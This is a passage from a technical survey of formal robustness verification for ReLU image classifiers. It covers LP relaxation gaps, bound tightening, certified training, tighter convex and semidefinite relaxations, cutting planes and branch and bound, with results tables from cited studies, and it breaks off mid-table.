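The network, the image and the radius determine the optimum of a linear program, so a faster computer would reproduce the 2019 LP-ALL results, apart from rounding and the tolerance of the search. The unfinished MILP results from that year could improve, because a better solver would decide more images. Each image it proved robust would raise the minimum loss that we can attribute to the relaxation. Progress has been limited where many neurons are unstable. Liao and colleagues reported in 2025 that a full MILP generally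 does not give accurate bounds on networks with hundreds of unstable neurons, even with a powerful commercial solver such as Gurobi.

This creates a selection effect in the exact results. A solver finishes most easily when few neurons are unstable, which is also when the LP relaxation has the fewest triangles and the least precision to lose. The small losses on the LP-trained networks are therefore unlikely to be typical of networks on which the solver runs out of time. A timed MILP run on Deep-1 and Deep-2 could still be informative, as it was on the adversarially trained fully connected network, because every additional image it proved robust would be a definite loss for the linear program.

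## Conditions that enlarge or remove the gap

If no neuron is unstable in the input region, every ReLU is a linear equation and the LP relaxation is exact at any depth, so depth alone cannot create a gap. The gap comes from unstable neurons, and its size depends on how loose their bounds are and how later layers weight their outputs. Whether the gap prevents a proof depends on the margin by which the property holds.

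### Unstable neurons and the input radius

The triangle for an unstable neuron has a base of length −L and a height of U, so its area is −L·U/2. Bounds of −1 and 1 give an area of 0.5, and bounds of −2 and 2 give an area of 2. Doubling the bounds quadruples the area but only doubles the largest error in the neuron's output. For intervals of the same width, the area is smaller when most of the interval lies on one side of zero. Bounds of −0.2 and 1.8 give an area of 0.18, compared with 0.5 for −1 and 1.

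A larger input radius adds triangles and enlarges the existing ones. Suppose two first-layer neurons have values of 0.1 and 0.3 at the original image, and a radius of ρ can move each value by up to ρ. At radius 0.2, the first neuron has bounds of −0.1 and 0.3 and a triangle of area 0.015, while the second is stable. At radius 0.4, both are unstable, with areas of 0.075 and 0.035, so the total area is more than seven times as large.

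The area of a neuron's triangle only roughly predicts the gap, because the error must also reach the output. If the next layer gives the neuron zero weight, its triangle cannot affect the margin. Even a neuron with a large weight causes no error if the linear program's optimal solution lies on the graph of its ReLU.

*Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Zhu, Ni and colleagues, 2020) uses this fact to measure how tight a relaxation is. The method runs the input that minimizes the relaxed problem through the real network. The true minimum lies between the relaxed minimum and the network's margin at that input, so the difference between the two is an upper limit on the gap. If the relaxed minimum is 0.2 and the margin is 0.5, the gap is at most 0.3. The paper also gives an example of a small classifier on which bound propagation is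 exact for many inputs even though some neurons are unstable.

The linear program sometimes misses fewer robust images at a larger radius, because fewer images are robust there. In the comparison by Salman and colleagues, the share it missed rose with the radius on the adversarially trained network with two hidden layers, but with LP-based training the share was lower at radius 0.4 than at 0.1.

### Loose bounds in early layers

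Loose bounds in early layers enlarge the triangle relaxations in later layers and can make a verifier treat stable neurons as unstable. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) counted the unstable neurons in each layer of an MNIST network with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. They compared interval arithmetic with the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, run with LP bounds.

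At radius 0.1, interval arithmetic and the verifier, which uses LP bounds, both found 61 unstable neurons in the first layer on average. In the second layer, interval arithmetic found 188 and the verifier 185. In the third, interval arithmetic found 70 and the verifier only 32, so more than half of the triangle relaxations that interval arithmetic would require in that layer were unnecessary. The LP bounds may also be loose, so the true number could be below 32.

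Even perfect bounds leave some error, because the triangles remain. In the earlier network that finds the maximum of several inputs, loose bounds account for 17 per cent of the error with three inputs and 64 per cent with ten, and the triangles account for the rest.

Optimisation-based bound tightening reduces the error from loose bounds by minimising and maximising each neuron's pre-activation value, layer by layer. These optimisation problems can be linear programs, as in LP-ALL, or MILPs, which give each neuron's exact range if the solver finishes.

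In *Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks*, Badilla, Goycoolea and colleagues (2023) compared the two versions on 96 fully connected MNIST networks. The networks had four architectures and varied in regularisation, a training penalty on large weights, and in pruning, which sets small weights to zero after training. The researchers allowed up to one hour to compute each bound. For comparison, they computed naive bounds, which are coarser than ordinary interval arithmetic because every neuron in a layer gets the same bound.

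LP bounds were usually close to MILP bounds. In the worst case, on a network with ten layers of 100 neurons, the LP bound was twice the MILP bound. Badilla and colleagues report that the relative difference grew exponentially from layer to layer, but do not give figures for each layer. The difference combines both sources of error, because the LP version also uses LP bounds for the earlier layers. The difference may understate the total error, since a MILP solver that runs out of time returns a valid bound that need not be exact.

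The LP bounds took less time to compute than the MILP bounds. The time saving was greatest on deeper networks under L1 regularisation, which penalises the absolute values of the weights, and on shallower networks under L2 regularisation, which penalises their squares. Heavier pruning reduced the time for MILP bounds more than the time for LP bounds.

Badilla and colleagues tested whether tighter bounds were worth the extra computing time by using each kind in exact verification problems at radius 0.18, with ten images per architecture. The solver had an hour per problem, not counting the time spent computing the bounds. It solved the most problems to optimality with MILP bounds, but LP bounds did better overall when the count included problems where the solver had narrowed the remaining uncertainty to less than 1 per cent.

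The best choice of bounds depended on the architecture. On shallow networks, naive, LP and MILP bounds all reached the 1 per cent level. LP bounds outperformed MILP bounds on the network with two layers of 800 neurons, while MILP bounds worked best on the deepest networks. Badilla and colleagues suggest using naive bounds in the first layers, LP bounds in the middle and MILP bounds in the deepest layers. Ten images per architecture is a small sample, but we would expect this pattern if errors in the bounds accumulate with depth.

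### Training for stable neurons

Training can also reduce the number of unstable neurons. Xiao and colleagues add a penalty for each neuron to the training loss:

−tanh(1 + L·U),

where tanh is a smooth function that rises from −1 to 1. When a neuron is stable, L·U is positive or zero and the penalty lies between about −0.76 and −1. When it is unstable, L·U equals minus twice the area of its triangle, so a larger triangle means a larger penalty. The penalty is 0 for bounds of −1 and 1, and about 0.995 for bounds of −2 and 2.

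The table shows the effect on their MNIST network at radius 0.1. Each row adds one technique to those above it. Neuron pruning replaces a ReLU with a fixed linear function if it is either on or off for fewer than 10 per cent of the training images.

| Training | Unstable neurons | Mean solve time (seconds) | Proved robust (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 1,518 | 2,970 | 19.00 | 99.17 |
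| + L1 regularisation | 505 | 22.0 | 82.17 | 99.00 |
| + pruning of small weights | 503 | 11.7 | 89.13 | 98.99 |
| + neuron pruning | 278 | 6.4 | 91.58 | 98.94 |
| + stability penalty | 101 | 0.49 | 94.33 | 98.68 |

The first row covers only 100 images, with a limit of one hour each, while the others cover the full test set with a limit of 120 seconds. A gradient attack failed on about 95 per cent of the images for all five networks. The techniques therefore mainly changed how much the solver could prove and had little effect on resistance to the attack. Pruning small weights halved the solve time but hardly changed the number of unstable neurons, so other factors also affect solve time.

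Making neurons more stable can reduce accuracy. In a separate comparison, a heavier penalty cut the number of unstable neurons by 84 per cent and made verification 65 times faster, but lowered test accuracy by one percentage point. Accuracy fell much more on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, where the penalty lowered it from 51 to 40 per cent while raising the share of images proved robust from 7 to 20 per cent. The penalty may also have made the network less robust, since attacks and solver results show that at most 31 per cent of images were truly robust without it and at most 23 per cent with it.

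Training can also offset the effect of a larger radius. Xiao and colleagues trained a separate MNIST network for each radius. In the networks trained without the stability penalty, the number of unstable neurons fell from 278 at radius 0.1 to 198 at 0.2 and 161 at 0.3, although increasing the radius in a fixed network would have made more neurons unstable. The mean solve time still rose from 6.4 to 11.8 seconds.

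These results come from an exact solver. Xiao and colleagues expect the penalty to help relaxations as well, because unstable neurons are the main source of relaxation error. The linear program missed few robust images on the LP-trained networks of Salman and colleagues, which supports this explanation.

A network trained to suit one relaxation may not suit another. Xiao and colleagues cite a case in which a certificate from one training method proved fewer than 10 per cent of images robust on a network trained with a different method, and the same was true when the methods were swapped. This cannot happen to the LP relaxation on a network trained with interval arithmetic, because it can prove everything that interval arithmetic can.

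### The paradox of certified training

Certified training computes the training loss from a relaxation's bounds, which pushes the network towards weights for which the relaxation can prove robustness. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) found that tighter relaxations often produce worse networks, although we would expect them to produce better ones. The paper compared five relaxations on four image datasets, using the same relaxation for training and certification. On a convolutional MNIST network at radius 0.3, the certified fraction was 86.8 per cent after training with interval arithmetic and 70.2 per cent after training with CROWN. None of the tighter relaxations consistently outperformed interval arithmetic.

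The cause is the training process. If a looser relaxation certifies an image for a network with given weights, a strictly tighter one does too. Jovanović and colleagues prove that the tighter relaxation therefore certifies at least as many images when each is used with its best possible weights. In practice, training adjusts the weights in small steps using the gradient of the loss, and some relaxations make these steps unreliable.

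CROWN's bounds can jump during training because a tiny change in a weight can switch its choice of lower limit for a ReLU with input z and output y, between y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z. Suppose a network computes ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x lies between −1 and 1 and training adjusts w. The true minimum is 1 for every w between −1 and 1. CROWN's lower bound is also 1 when w is at most 0, but it equals w when w is positive. The bound drops from 1 to almost 0 as w passes zero, and the gradient on either side does not reflect the drop. Interval arithmetic gives the correct minimum throughout. So does the full linear program, which uses both lower limits, so the jump comes from CROWN's use of only one lower limit and not from the triangle relaxation.

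Jovanović and colleagues also found that some bounds respond in a complicated way to changes in the weights. If we shift the first layer's weights along a straight line, the bounds from interval arithmetic are piecewise linear in the size of the shift. CROWN's bounds are ratios of polynomials whose degree can grow exponentially with the number of layers. A training loss built from CROWN's bounds can therefore have many poor local minima where training gets stuck.

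In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) reduce both problems by averaging the loss over small random changes to the weights. They certified every network with the same complete verifier, so differences in the certified fraction come from training. With ordinary gradients, interval arithmetic gave the best results for their small convolutional network in all four combinations of dataset and radius.

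Smoothing put DeepPoly training ahead of interval arithmetic at small radii. At radius 2/255 on CIFAR-10, smoothed training with DeepPoly certified 38.95 per cent of the images, compared with 37.69 per cent for ordinary training with interval arithmetic. At 8/255, interval arithmetic was still ahead, with 25.72 per cent against 22.19 per cent.

The paradox was absent in one of the larger networks tested, even before smoothing. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, ordinary DeepPoly training certified 53.16 per cent of the images, compared with 45.36 per cent for interval arithmetic. Smoothing raised the DeepPoly result to 54.91 per cent, slightly above the 53.81 per cent of the best method based on interval arithmetic. That method certified 63.24 per cent on a still larger network, where DeepPoly was too computationally demanding to use.

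Interval arithmetic was still the usual way to compute bounds for the training loss in 2026, and De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, describes it as the most successful. The leading methods combine these bounds with adversarial examples during training, then verify the finished network with tighter relaxations and branch and bound. De Palma notes that the resulting networks still classify ordinary images less accurately than adversarially trained ones.

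Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, tuned older and newer training methods based on interval arithmetic. At radius 8/255 on CIFAR-10, they found little progress since the first of these methods, and plain interval training was among the best when ordinary accuracy mattered more. They did not test training with full CROWN or DeepPoly bounds, so their results do not show whether a tighter relaxation could do better.

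### The margin and the question being asked

A verifier rules out each rival class separately, so the same gap can block one proof and not another for a single image. Suppose the gap is 0.6 for every rival class of an image of a 4. If the true minimum margin is 5 against class 0 and 0.4 against class 9, the LP bounds are 4.4 and −0.2, so of these two proofs, only the one against class 9 fails. The image remains uncertified even if the proofs against the other eight classes succeed, but a verifier can use the exact encoding for class 9 alone.

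If the true minimum against class 9 were −0.5, the image would not be robust and no relaxation could certify it. A deeper network can therefore have a larger gap without a lower certified fraction if its margins are large enough or the additional error occurs on images that are not robust.

Relaxation error matters more when computing an output range than when proving that the output stays below a threshold, because any error in either bound makes the range too wide. For the earlier network whose output is always 0, the linear program gives a range from −1/2 to 1/2. This is enough to prove that the output stays below 1, but it is a poor estimate of the range.

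Any gap at the true minimum adversarial distance also reduces the certified radius. The true minimum margin there is zero, so a gap makes the LP bound negative.

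## What adding constraints shows about the missing dependencies

One way to measure how many images a verifier fails to certify because of a missing dependency is to restore the dependency and count how many more images it certifies. Tighter convex relaxations do this by adding constraints that every real computation of the network satisfies but some solutions of the triangle relaxation violate. The increase is a lower limit on the number of images lost, since the new constraints may restore only part of the dependency. It is a fair measure only if the rest of the verifier stays the same, and several published comparisons change other parts of the verifier too.

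### One neuron and all its inputs

The triangle relates a neuron's output to its weighted sum and ignores which inputs produced that sum. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* replaces it with the convex hull of the neuron's output over the whole box of its inputs. For the neuron y₁ = ReLU(v₁ + v₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1, the triangle's upper limit is

y₁ ≤ (v₁ + v₂)/2 + 1.

The hull has two upper limits, y₁ ≤ v₁ + 1 and y₁ ≤ v₂ + 1. The triangle's limit is their average, so it is looser wherever v₁ and v₂ differ. For the second neuron of the earlier example, y₂ = ReLU(v₁ − v₂), the hull gives y₂ ≤ v₁ + 1 and y₂ ≤ 1 − v₂. Adding y₁ ≤ v₂ + 1 to y₂ ≤ 1 − v₂ gives y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2, which is the true maximum, whereas the LP relaxation gave 3.

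Constraints on one neuron at a time remove the loss in that example, even though it looked like a missing link between two neurons, because the constraints for both neurons contain their shared input v₂. In the network whose output is always zero, the hull of d = ReLU(a − b) includes d ≤ a, so it gives the same bounds as the joint hulls, 0 and 1/2. The hull cannot help with ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), because the hull of a neuron with a single input is the triangle.

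A neuron can have up to 1,260 of these upper limits with ten inputs and up to about 5 × 10³⁰ with 100. The paper gives an algorithm that finds the limit a proposed solution violates most, in time proportional to the number of inputs, so a verifier does not have to list them all. The paper's LP-based verifier, OptC2V, solves the triangle program, then for three rounds adds the most violated limit for each neuron and solves again. It does this for both the pre-activation bounds and the final margin.

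The table gives results for the first 1,000 test images. Misclassified images count as not certified. "6 × 100" means six layers of 100 neurons, and times are averages per image.

| Network | Radius | Triangle LP (%) | OptC2V (%) | Attack fails (%) | LP time (s) | OptC2V time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 × 100 | 0.026 | 20.1 | 42.9 | 84.2 | 50.5 | 136.7 |
| MNIST, 9 × 100 | 0.026 | 22.3 | 38.4 | 82.0 | 385.6 | 759.4 |
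| MNIST, 6 × 200 | 0.015 | 34.4 | 60.1 | 90.1 | 218.2 | 402.8 |
| MNIST, 9 × 200 | 0.015 | 30.7 | 52.8 | 91.1 | 2,824.7 | 3,450.7 |
| MNIST, ConvSmall | 0.12 | 24.2 | 43.6 | 74.6 | 23.1 | 55.4 |
| MNIST, ConvBig | 0.3 | 74.3 | 77.1 | 83.1 | 24.9 | 102.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvSmall | 2/255 | 37.3 | 39.8 | 48.2 | 38.1 | 104.8 |

Both methods use the same code and solver and differ only in the added constraints, so any gain comes from those constraints. The gain was 16 to 26 percentage points on the five networks without adversarial training and about 3 points on the other two, where the linear program was already within 11 points of the attack's result. Part of the gain is indirect, because the constraints also tighten the pre-activation bounds.

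Among the fully connected networks, the gain fell from 22.8 points with six layers to 16.1 with nine at width 100, and from 25.7 to 22.1 at width 200. The triangle LP alone certified slightly more images on the deeper network at width 100 and slightly fewer at width 200. With one trained network of each shape, these differences could easily come from training.

The paper also used the new constraints in a bound propagation algorithm, FastC2V, which replaces the triangle's sloping side with one of them at a time. FastC2V certified more images than the full triangle LP on six of the seven networks. On the 9 × 200 network, it certified 39.2 per cent in 57 seconds per image, while solving the triangle LP exactly certified 30.7 per cent in 47 minutes.

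### Several neurons in one layer

*Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, 2019) describes groups of neurons jointly. Its verifier, kPoly, groups k neurons from one layer and bounds sums and differences of their pre-activation values. It then splits the resulting region into the 2ᵏ on/off cases and takes the convex hull of all the cases together.

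For the pair x₁ = v₁ + v₂ and x₂ = v₁ − v₂, the joint description adds

2y₁ + 2y₂ − x₁ − x₂ ≤ 2.

Since 2·ReLU(x) − x equals |x|, this amounts to |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 2. The triangles limit each absolute value to 2 separately, so they allow a total of 4. In Singh and colleagues' example, a later neuron computes y₁ + 2y₂, and the new constraint lowers its upper bound from 5 to the true maximum of 4. The single-neuron hulls above would also give 4, but only the joint description handles ReLU(x) − ReLU(x).

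The most informative test used 100 images on the MNIST ConvSmall network. The verifier certified 20 of them with separate triangles and 35 with joint constraints. Both runs used pre-activation bounds from DeepPoly, so the gain comes from the joint constraints in the final program. The verifier still certified 34 when Singh and colleagues grouped neurons at random instead of grouping those with the largest triangles. The triangle version took 9 seconds per image, while kPoly, which uses the joint constraints, averaged 477 seconds over the full set of images.

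Singh and colleagues also measured the volume of the box of output bounds for the 9 × 200 network. Describing neurons in threes instead of singly reduced the volume by a factor of about 1.5 billion. The box has ten dimensions, one per class, so each output's range shrank on average by a factor of about 8. Going from single neurons to pairs shrank the range by a factor of 5, and going from pairs to triples shrank it by a further factor of only 1.7.

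On the seven networks in the table above, OptC2V certified more images than kPoly on five and slightly fewer on two. The two verifiers also compute their pre-activation bounds differently, so this result does not show that the single-neuron hull restores more information. On the fully connected networks, kPoly used the exact integer encoding to tighten bounds in the second layer. On ConvBig, kPoly certified 73.6 per cent of images, less than the 74.3 per cent certified by the plain triangle LP, which computed its hidden bounds by solving linear programs.

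Shmuel and Katz ask whether a few joint constraints are enough. Their method scores the neurons and picks two or three from the most promising layer. It adds joint constraints only for those neurons, 4 for a pair or 20 for a triple. To find each constraint's constant, it bounds every on/off combination separately and keeps the weakest bound, which holds for all of them. It may repeat the procedure up to ten times.

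Marabou, a complete verifier that normally uses DeepPoly for its bounds, was tested with and without the method on 344 robustness queries for small MNIST networks, with a limit of 235 minutes. It solved 202 queries without the method and 301 with the selected joint constraints. With joint constraints for nearly all neurons, it solved only 94 because computing them used up the time. The improvement was largest on a network with eight layers of 100 neurons, where the number of solved queries rose from 33 to 98 out of 100. On a similar network with five layers, it rose only from 97 to 100.

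These counts include queries where the verifier found a violation, so they are not certified fractions. The networks also used other activation functions, mainly variants of ReLU. The new method solves linear programs after adding its constraints, whereas the DeepPoly baseline solves none. Some of the gain may therefore come from solving the linear programs rather than from the joint constraints.

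### Products of neuron values

A semidefinite relaxation adds variables that stand for products of neuron values. Raghunathan and colleagues start from the fact that y = ReLU(x) holds exactly when y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y(y − x) = 0. The last condition is linear in the products y² and xy. The relaxation arranges the product variables in a matrix and requires it to be positive semidefinite, meaning that the square of any weighted sum of neuron values, computed from the matrix, is never negative. The problem is convex because the relaxation does not require each product variable to equal the actual product.

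In the two-neuron example, let t = 2y − x, which equals |x| in the real network. The condition y² = xy gives t² = x², so

t₁² + t₂² = x₁² + x₂² = 2v₁² + 2v₂² ≤ 4.

The sum t₁ + t₂ is then at most 2√2, compared with 4 under the triangle constraints and a true maximum of 2. Since y₁ + y₂ = v₁ + (t₁ + t₂)/2, the semidefinite bound is 1 + √2, or about 2.41, which is between the LP bound of 3 and the true maximum of 2.

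Raghunathan and colleagues prove that this advantage grows with the size of the layer. They take one hidden layer of m neurons with n inputs between −1 and 1, draw every weight at random from −1 and 1, and maximise the sum of the outputs. The LP bound is always at least mn/2. With high probability, the semidefinite bound is at most a constant times m√n + n√m. If there are as many neurons as inputs, the LP bound grows like n² and the semidefinite bound grows no faster than n¹·⁵. This entire difference arises within the layer, because a network with one hidden layer has no dependencies between layers to lose.

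They also tested three trained MNIST networks at radius 0.1, using 1,000 images. The first network's training penalised a bound on its gradient.

| Training | Hidden layers | LP certified (%) | Semidefinite certified (%) | Attack fails (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient bound | 500 | 3 | 80 | 85 |
| LP-based | 500 | 78 | 80 | 82 |
| Adversarial | 200, 100, 50 | 0 | 82 | 91 |

For the first two networks, interval arithmetic gives exact pre-activation bounds, so loose bounds don't affect the results. A typical input region left 75 per cent of the neurons unstable in the gradient-trained network and 20 per cent in the LP-trained one, which is consistent with the difference in what the linear program could prove. For the third network, both relaxations used interval bounds in every layer. Tighter bounds would have helped the linear program, so its 0 per cent result overstates how much precision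 the triangle relaxation loses. A semidefinite bound took about 25 minutes to compute and an LP bound about 5.

Because the matrix covers the whole network, it includes products of values in different layers, but these do not always help. For the network whose output is always zero, the semidefinite upper bound is still 1/2. A stronger version, the doubly nonnegative relaxation, also requires the product of two nonnegative quantities to be nonnegative. Both y and y − x are nonnegative for every ReLU, so it can constrain the product of any two such quantities, even from different layers.

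This is enough to prove that the output is zero. Recall that a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(−x) and d = ReLU(a − b).

- Within the first layer, the product (a − x)(b + x) cannot be negative, and neither can the square (a − b − x)². Using ax = a² and −bx = b², these two conditions become ab + a² + b² ≥ x² and x² ≥ a² + b² + 2ab. Together they require ab ≤ 0, and since ab cannot be negative, ab = 0.
- Between the layers, the product a(d − a + b) cannot be negative, so ad ≥ a². The ReLU condition for d gives d² = ad − bd. Then (a − d)² = a² − ad − bd, which is at most 0, so a = d.

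The second step multiplies an output in one layer by a quantity in the next. Layerwise relaxations have no such products, so none of them could lower the upper bound below 1/2.

Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026), in *(DNN)²*, solve this relaxation with a faster method that represents the large matrix by two columns of numbers. On 100 networks, its bound matched the exact MILP optimum in 95 per cent of cases. The networks had two inputs, one output and random, untrained weights, with only one hidden layer of ten neurons, so the experiment tests only the loss within a layer.

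A separate test varied the number of hidden layers, each with four neurons. The ordinary semidefinite bounds became looser as layers were added, while the new bounds stayed within 0.0001 of the optimum in most cases. Zhang and colleagues report that the doubly nonnegative relaxation itself was exact in all but two instances. The other gaps came from the faster method, which can stop at a suboptimal solution. Such a solution does not give a valid bound, so the method needs an extra check, which currently takes as much computation as solving a semidefinite program of the original size. A direct solver ran out of memory on a network with 11 hidden layers of 11 neurons. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the relaxation stays exact on larger, trained networks.

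### Correlations that survive a change of shape

Bound propagation can use some of the same information with much less computation. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, consider perturbations of limited Euclidean length, which form a ball. A layer's weights stretch and tilt the ball into an ellipsoid, and the tilt reflects which neurons rise and fall together. Most bound propagation methods enclose the ellipsoid in a box, which discards the tilt.

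Suppose two neurons both have the pre-activation value x, between −1 and 1. Their joint values lie on the line segment from (−1, −1) to (1, 1), but the box formed by their separate bounds also contains impossible combinations such as (1, −1). An earlier method, SDP-CROWN, adds an ellipse whose axes must be parallel to those of the box. Here the ellipse is a circle of radius √2, which passes through (1, −1) and so does not exclude it. Affine-image propagation keeps the segment itself, so its bounds need to hold only where the two values are equal. It therefore preserves the dependency between neurons in the same layer. In deeper layers, the method starts from an approximation of the previous layer's outputs, and any impossible combinations in that approximation carry over.

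Chiu and colleagues tested five convolutional networks that were not trained to limit how sharply their output can change, and applied the new constraint only to the first layer of each.

| Network | Euclidean radius | Box only (%) | SDP-CROWN (%) | Affine image (%) | Attack fails (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normal training | 0.15 | 3 | 42 | 69 | 98 |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.25 | 0 | 33 | 90.5 | 98.5 |
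| CIFAR-10, normal training | 8/255 | 5 | 34.5 | 51.5 | 75.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 32/255 | 0.5 | 9 | 39.5 | 63.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv4 | 32/255 | 0.5 | 14.5 | 37.5 | 53 |

The new method took 4 to 25 seconds per image, and SDP-CROWN took 7 to 8. The gain of 17 to 57.5 points comes from both the added constraint and a freer choice of slopes for the linear bounds. Chiu and colleagues tested the two changes separately and found that each tightened the margin bounds. The figures do not carry over to limits on each pixel, because methods based on boxes are at a particular disadvantage when the perturbations are limited to a ball. In n dimensions, the smallest box around a ball reaches √n times as far from the centre as the ball does.

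### Cuts that link on and off states

A cut is a linear constraint that removes some relaxed solutions without removing any output the network can produce. Cuts can involve the binary variables of neurons in different layers. In Botoeva and colleagues' example, the second-layer neuron r = ReLU(p − q) must be on whenever the neuron for q is off. Here p lies between 0 and 2, and we can take q to be ReLU(v), with v between −1 and 1. Writing Q and R for the binary variables of q and r, the rule becomes

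Q + R ≥ 1.

At v = −1 and p = 0, the constraints on q force q = 0 and Q = 0. The constraints on r become r ≤ 2R and r ≤ 1 − R, so the linear program allows R = 1/3 and r = 2/3, although the true value of r is 0. The cut requires R = 1, which forces r = 0. If the network's output is r − p − v, with v carried forward by a stable neuron, the cut lowers the linear program's maximum from 5/3 to the true maximum of 1.

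Constraints on the on/off states alone do not always close the gap between the linear program's bounds and the true ones. In the network whose output is always zero, only two on/off patterns occur, and they are opposites. Setting every binary variable to 1/2 gives the midpoint of the two patterns, which satisfies every linear constraint that both patterns satisfy. The linear program can still reach both of its wrong bounds at this midpoint, so closing the gap requires cuts that include the outputs themselves, such as a ≤ d and d ≤ a.

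GCP-CROWN, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, accepts cuts of either kind. It gives the exact encoding to an integer-programming solver and adds the cuts the solver derives to a bound propagation algorithm that runs on GPUs. The solver works on all the layers at once, so its cuts can link any of them.

BICCOS, by Zhou and colleagues (2024), infers cuts from its own branch-and-bound search. Suppose the search proves the property for every input that leaves neurons 1 and 2 on and neuron 3 off. With binary variables z₁, z₂ and z₃, the constraint

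z₁ + z₂ − z₃ ≤ 1

excludes that combination from the rest of the search. If the proof still works without neuron 2, the verifier can use the stronger cut z₁ ≤ z₃, which excludes a quarter of all on/off patterns instead of an eighth. The excluded combination may well be one the network can produce. The cut is valid because no adversarial example remains there, so its benefit is not purely a measure of lost dependencies. Shmuel and Katz add that a method which needs earlier branching cannot tighten the first round of bounds.

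Chiu and colleagues tested BICCOS and β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound verifier without cuts, on Euclidean perturbations. They left out GCP-CROWN because its solver could not generate suitable cuts for these perturbations. With a limit of 150 seconds per image, BICCOS certified between 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points more images than β-CROWN on eight of 14 networks and the same share on the other six. All the percentages are multiples of 0.5, which suggests about 200 images per network, so a gain of one point would be two images.

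### Whether the larger loss lies within or between layers

The gradient-trained network with 500 hidden neurons gives the clearest measurement. It has one hidden layer and exact pre-activation bounds, so only within-layer dependencies can explain the increase from 3 to 80 per cent. No comparable figure exists for dependencies between layers. The small gains from BICCOS do not measure these dependencies well, because β-CROWN already splits neurons in several layers, and each split restores some of the information that a cut would add. Also, neither BICCOS nor GCP-CROWN restricts its cuts to neurons in different layers.

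Within-layer constraints therefore account for most of the improvement measured so far, but this partly reflects which constraints researchers have tested in isolation. The improvement attributed to each constraint also depends on the order in which a verifier adds them. In the two-neuron example, either the single-neuron hulls or the joint constraint alone lowers the bound from 3 to 2, so whichever is added second appears to contribute nothing.

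A direct test would need networks with at least two hidden layers and one fixed set of pre-activation bounds. It would add within-layer constraints to one copy of the linear program, between-layer constraints to a second and both to a third. The doubly nonnegative relaxation suits this test because an experimenter could leave out only the products that join different layers. None of these studies ran such a test. On the five networks where OptC2V gained most, 30 to 44 per cent of the images remained neither certified nor successfully attacked. The results do not show how much of this remainder is due to missing within-layer constraints, missing between-layer constraints or adversarial examples that the attack failed to find.

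## Exact and partly exact encodings under a time limit

With unlimited time, a solver using an exact encoding would decide every image that the tightened relaxations left open. With a time limit, it may stop with only a lower bound on the margin, somewhere between the LP bound and the true minimum. That bound can be looser than the one from a partly exact encoding that the solver has time to finish.

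### Branch and bound on two neurons

A branch-and-bound verifier begins with the relaxed bound for the whole problem. If the bound is positive, the property holds. Otherwise the verifier picks an unstable neuron and splits the problem into two subproblems, one with the neuron on (x ≥ 0 and y = x) and one with it off (x ≤ 0 and y = 0). It bounds both, discards any with a positive bound and splits the rest again. Every allowed input belongs to at least one subproblem, so the property holds once the verifier has discarded them all. The linear program for a subproblem is exact when every neuron has a fixed state, so the search must eventually end.

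The earlier network with q = ReLU(v) and r = ReLU(p − q) illustrates the steps. Here p lies between 0 and 2, and v between −1 and 1. The margin 1.5 − (r − p − v) has a true minimum of 0.5, but the linear program gives a lower bound of −1/6, so the verifier has to split. Suppose it splits on the neuron that outputs q.

- If that neuron is on, then v ≥ 0 and q = v. The value p − v still ranges from −1 to 2, so the second neuron stays unstable. Its triangle gives r − p − v ≤ 2/3, and the margin is at least 5/6.
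- If it is off, then v ≤ 0 and q = 0. The second neuron's pre-activation value is now p, which is never negative, so that neuron must be on and r = p. The margin becomes 1.5 + v, which is at least 0.5.

Both bounds are positive, so two subproblems are enough, although two neurons have four on/off combinations.

The verifier can prove the off case without another split only if it recomputes the second neuron's bounds after the first split. With the old lower bound of −1, the triangle still allows r = 2/3 at p = 0 and v = −1, and the margin bound stays at −1/6. The verifier then has to split the second neuron too and ends with three subproblems. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al., 2025) explains that existing implementations usually keep the original hidden-layer bounds. Hidden neurons outnumber outputs by several orders of magnitude, and recomputing all their bounds takes more time than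 the tighter relaxation saves.

A search that stops early has proved only the lowest bound among the subproblems still open. If the verifier in the example stopped after bounding the on case, its bound for the whole problem would still be −1/6, because it would not yet have bounded the off case separately.

A longer time limit may help little. If the verifier cannot discard any subproblems, each further level of splitting doubles their number, so raising the limit from 30 to 2,000 seconds allows only about six more levels.

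### Full MILP on a network with 500 neurons

Liao and colleagues observed this on the earlier MNIST network with five layers of 100 neurons. α,β-CROWN certified 35 per cent of the images with a limit of 30 seconds each. Raising the limit to 2,000 seconds increased this only to 40 per cent, with an average time of 1,026 seconds. The attack-based upper bound was far higher, at 90 per cent. A full MILP also certified 40 per cent, but with a limit of 10,000 seconds and an average of about 6,100. With the same 10,000-second limit, two other complete verifiers, Marabou and NNenum, certified 28 and 49 per cent respectively.

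Liao and colleagues also compared a full MILP, stopped at various times, with programs that gave binary variables to only a few neurons. They measured the average distance between the lower and upper bounds of the neurons in one late layer, using the same bounds for all earlier layers. The full MILP narrowed this distance to 2.80 in 407 seconds, and a program with six binary variables did so in 21 seconds. A program with eight reached 2.69 in 27 seconds, while the full MILP was still at 2.74 after 606 seconds. Given enough time, the full MILP would produce bounds at least as tight, because it contains every constraint of the smaller program and more.

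The benefit of each additional binary variable also shrinks. The next table gives the time and the average distance between bounds in the third layer of the 5 × 100 network, for one image.

| Binary variables | Time (s) | Average distance between bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 | 1.76 |
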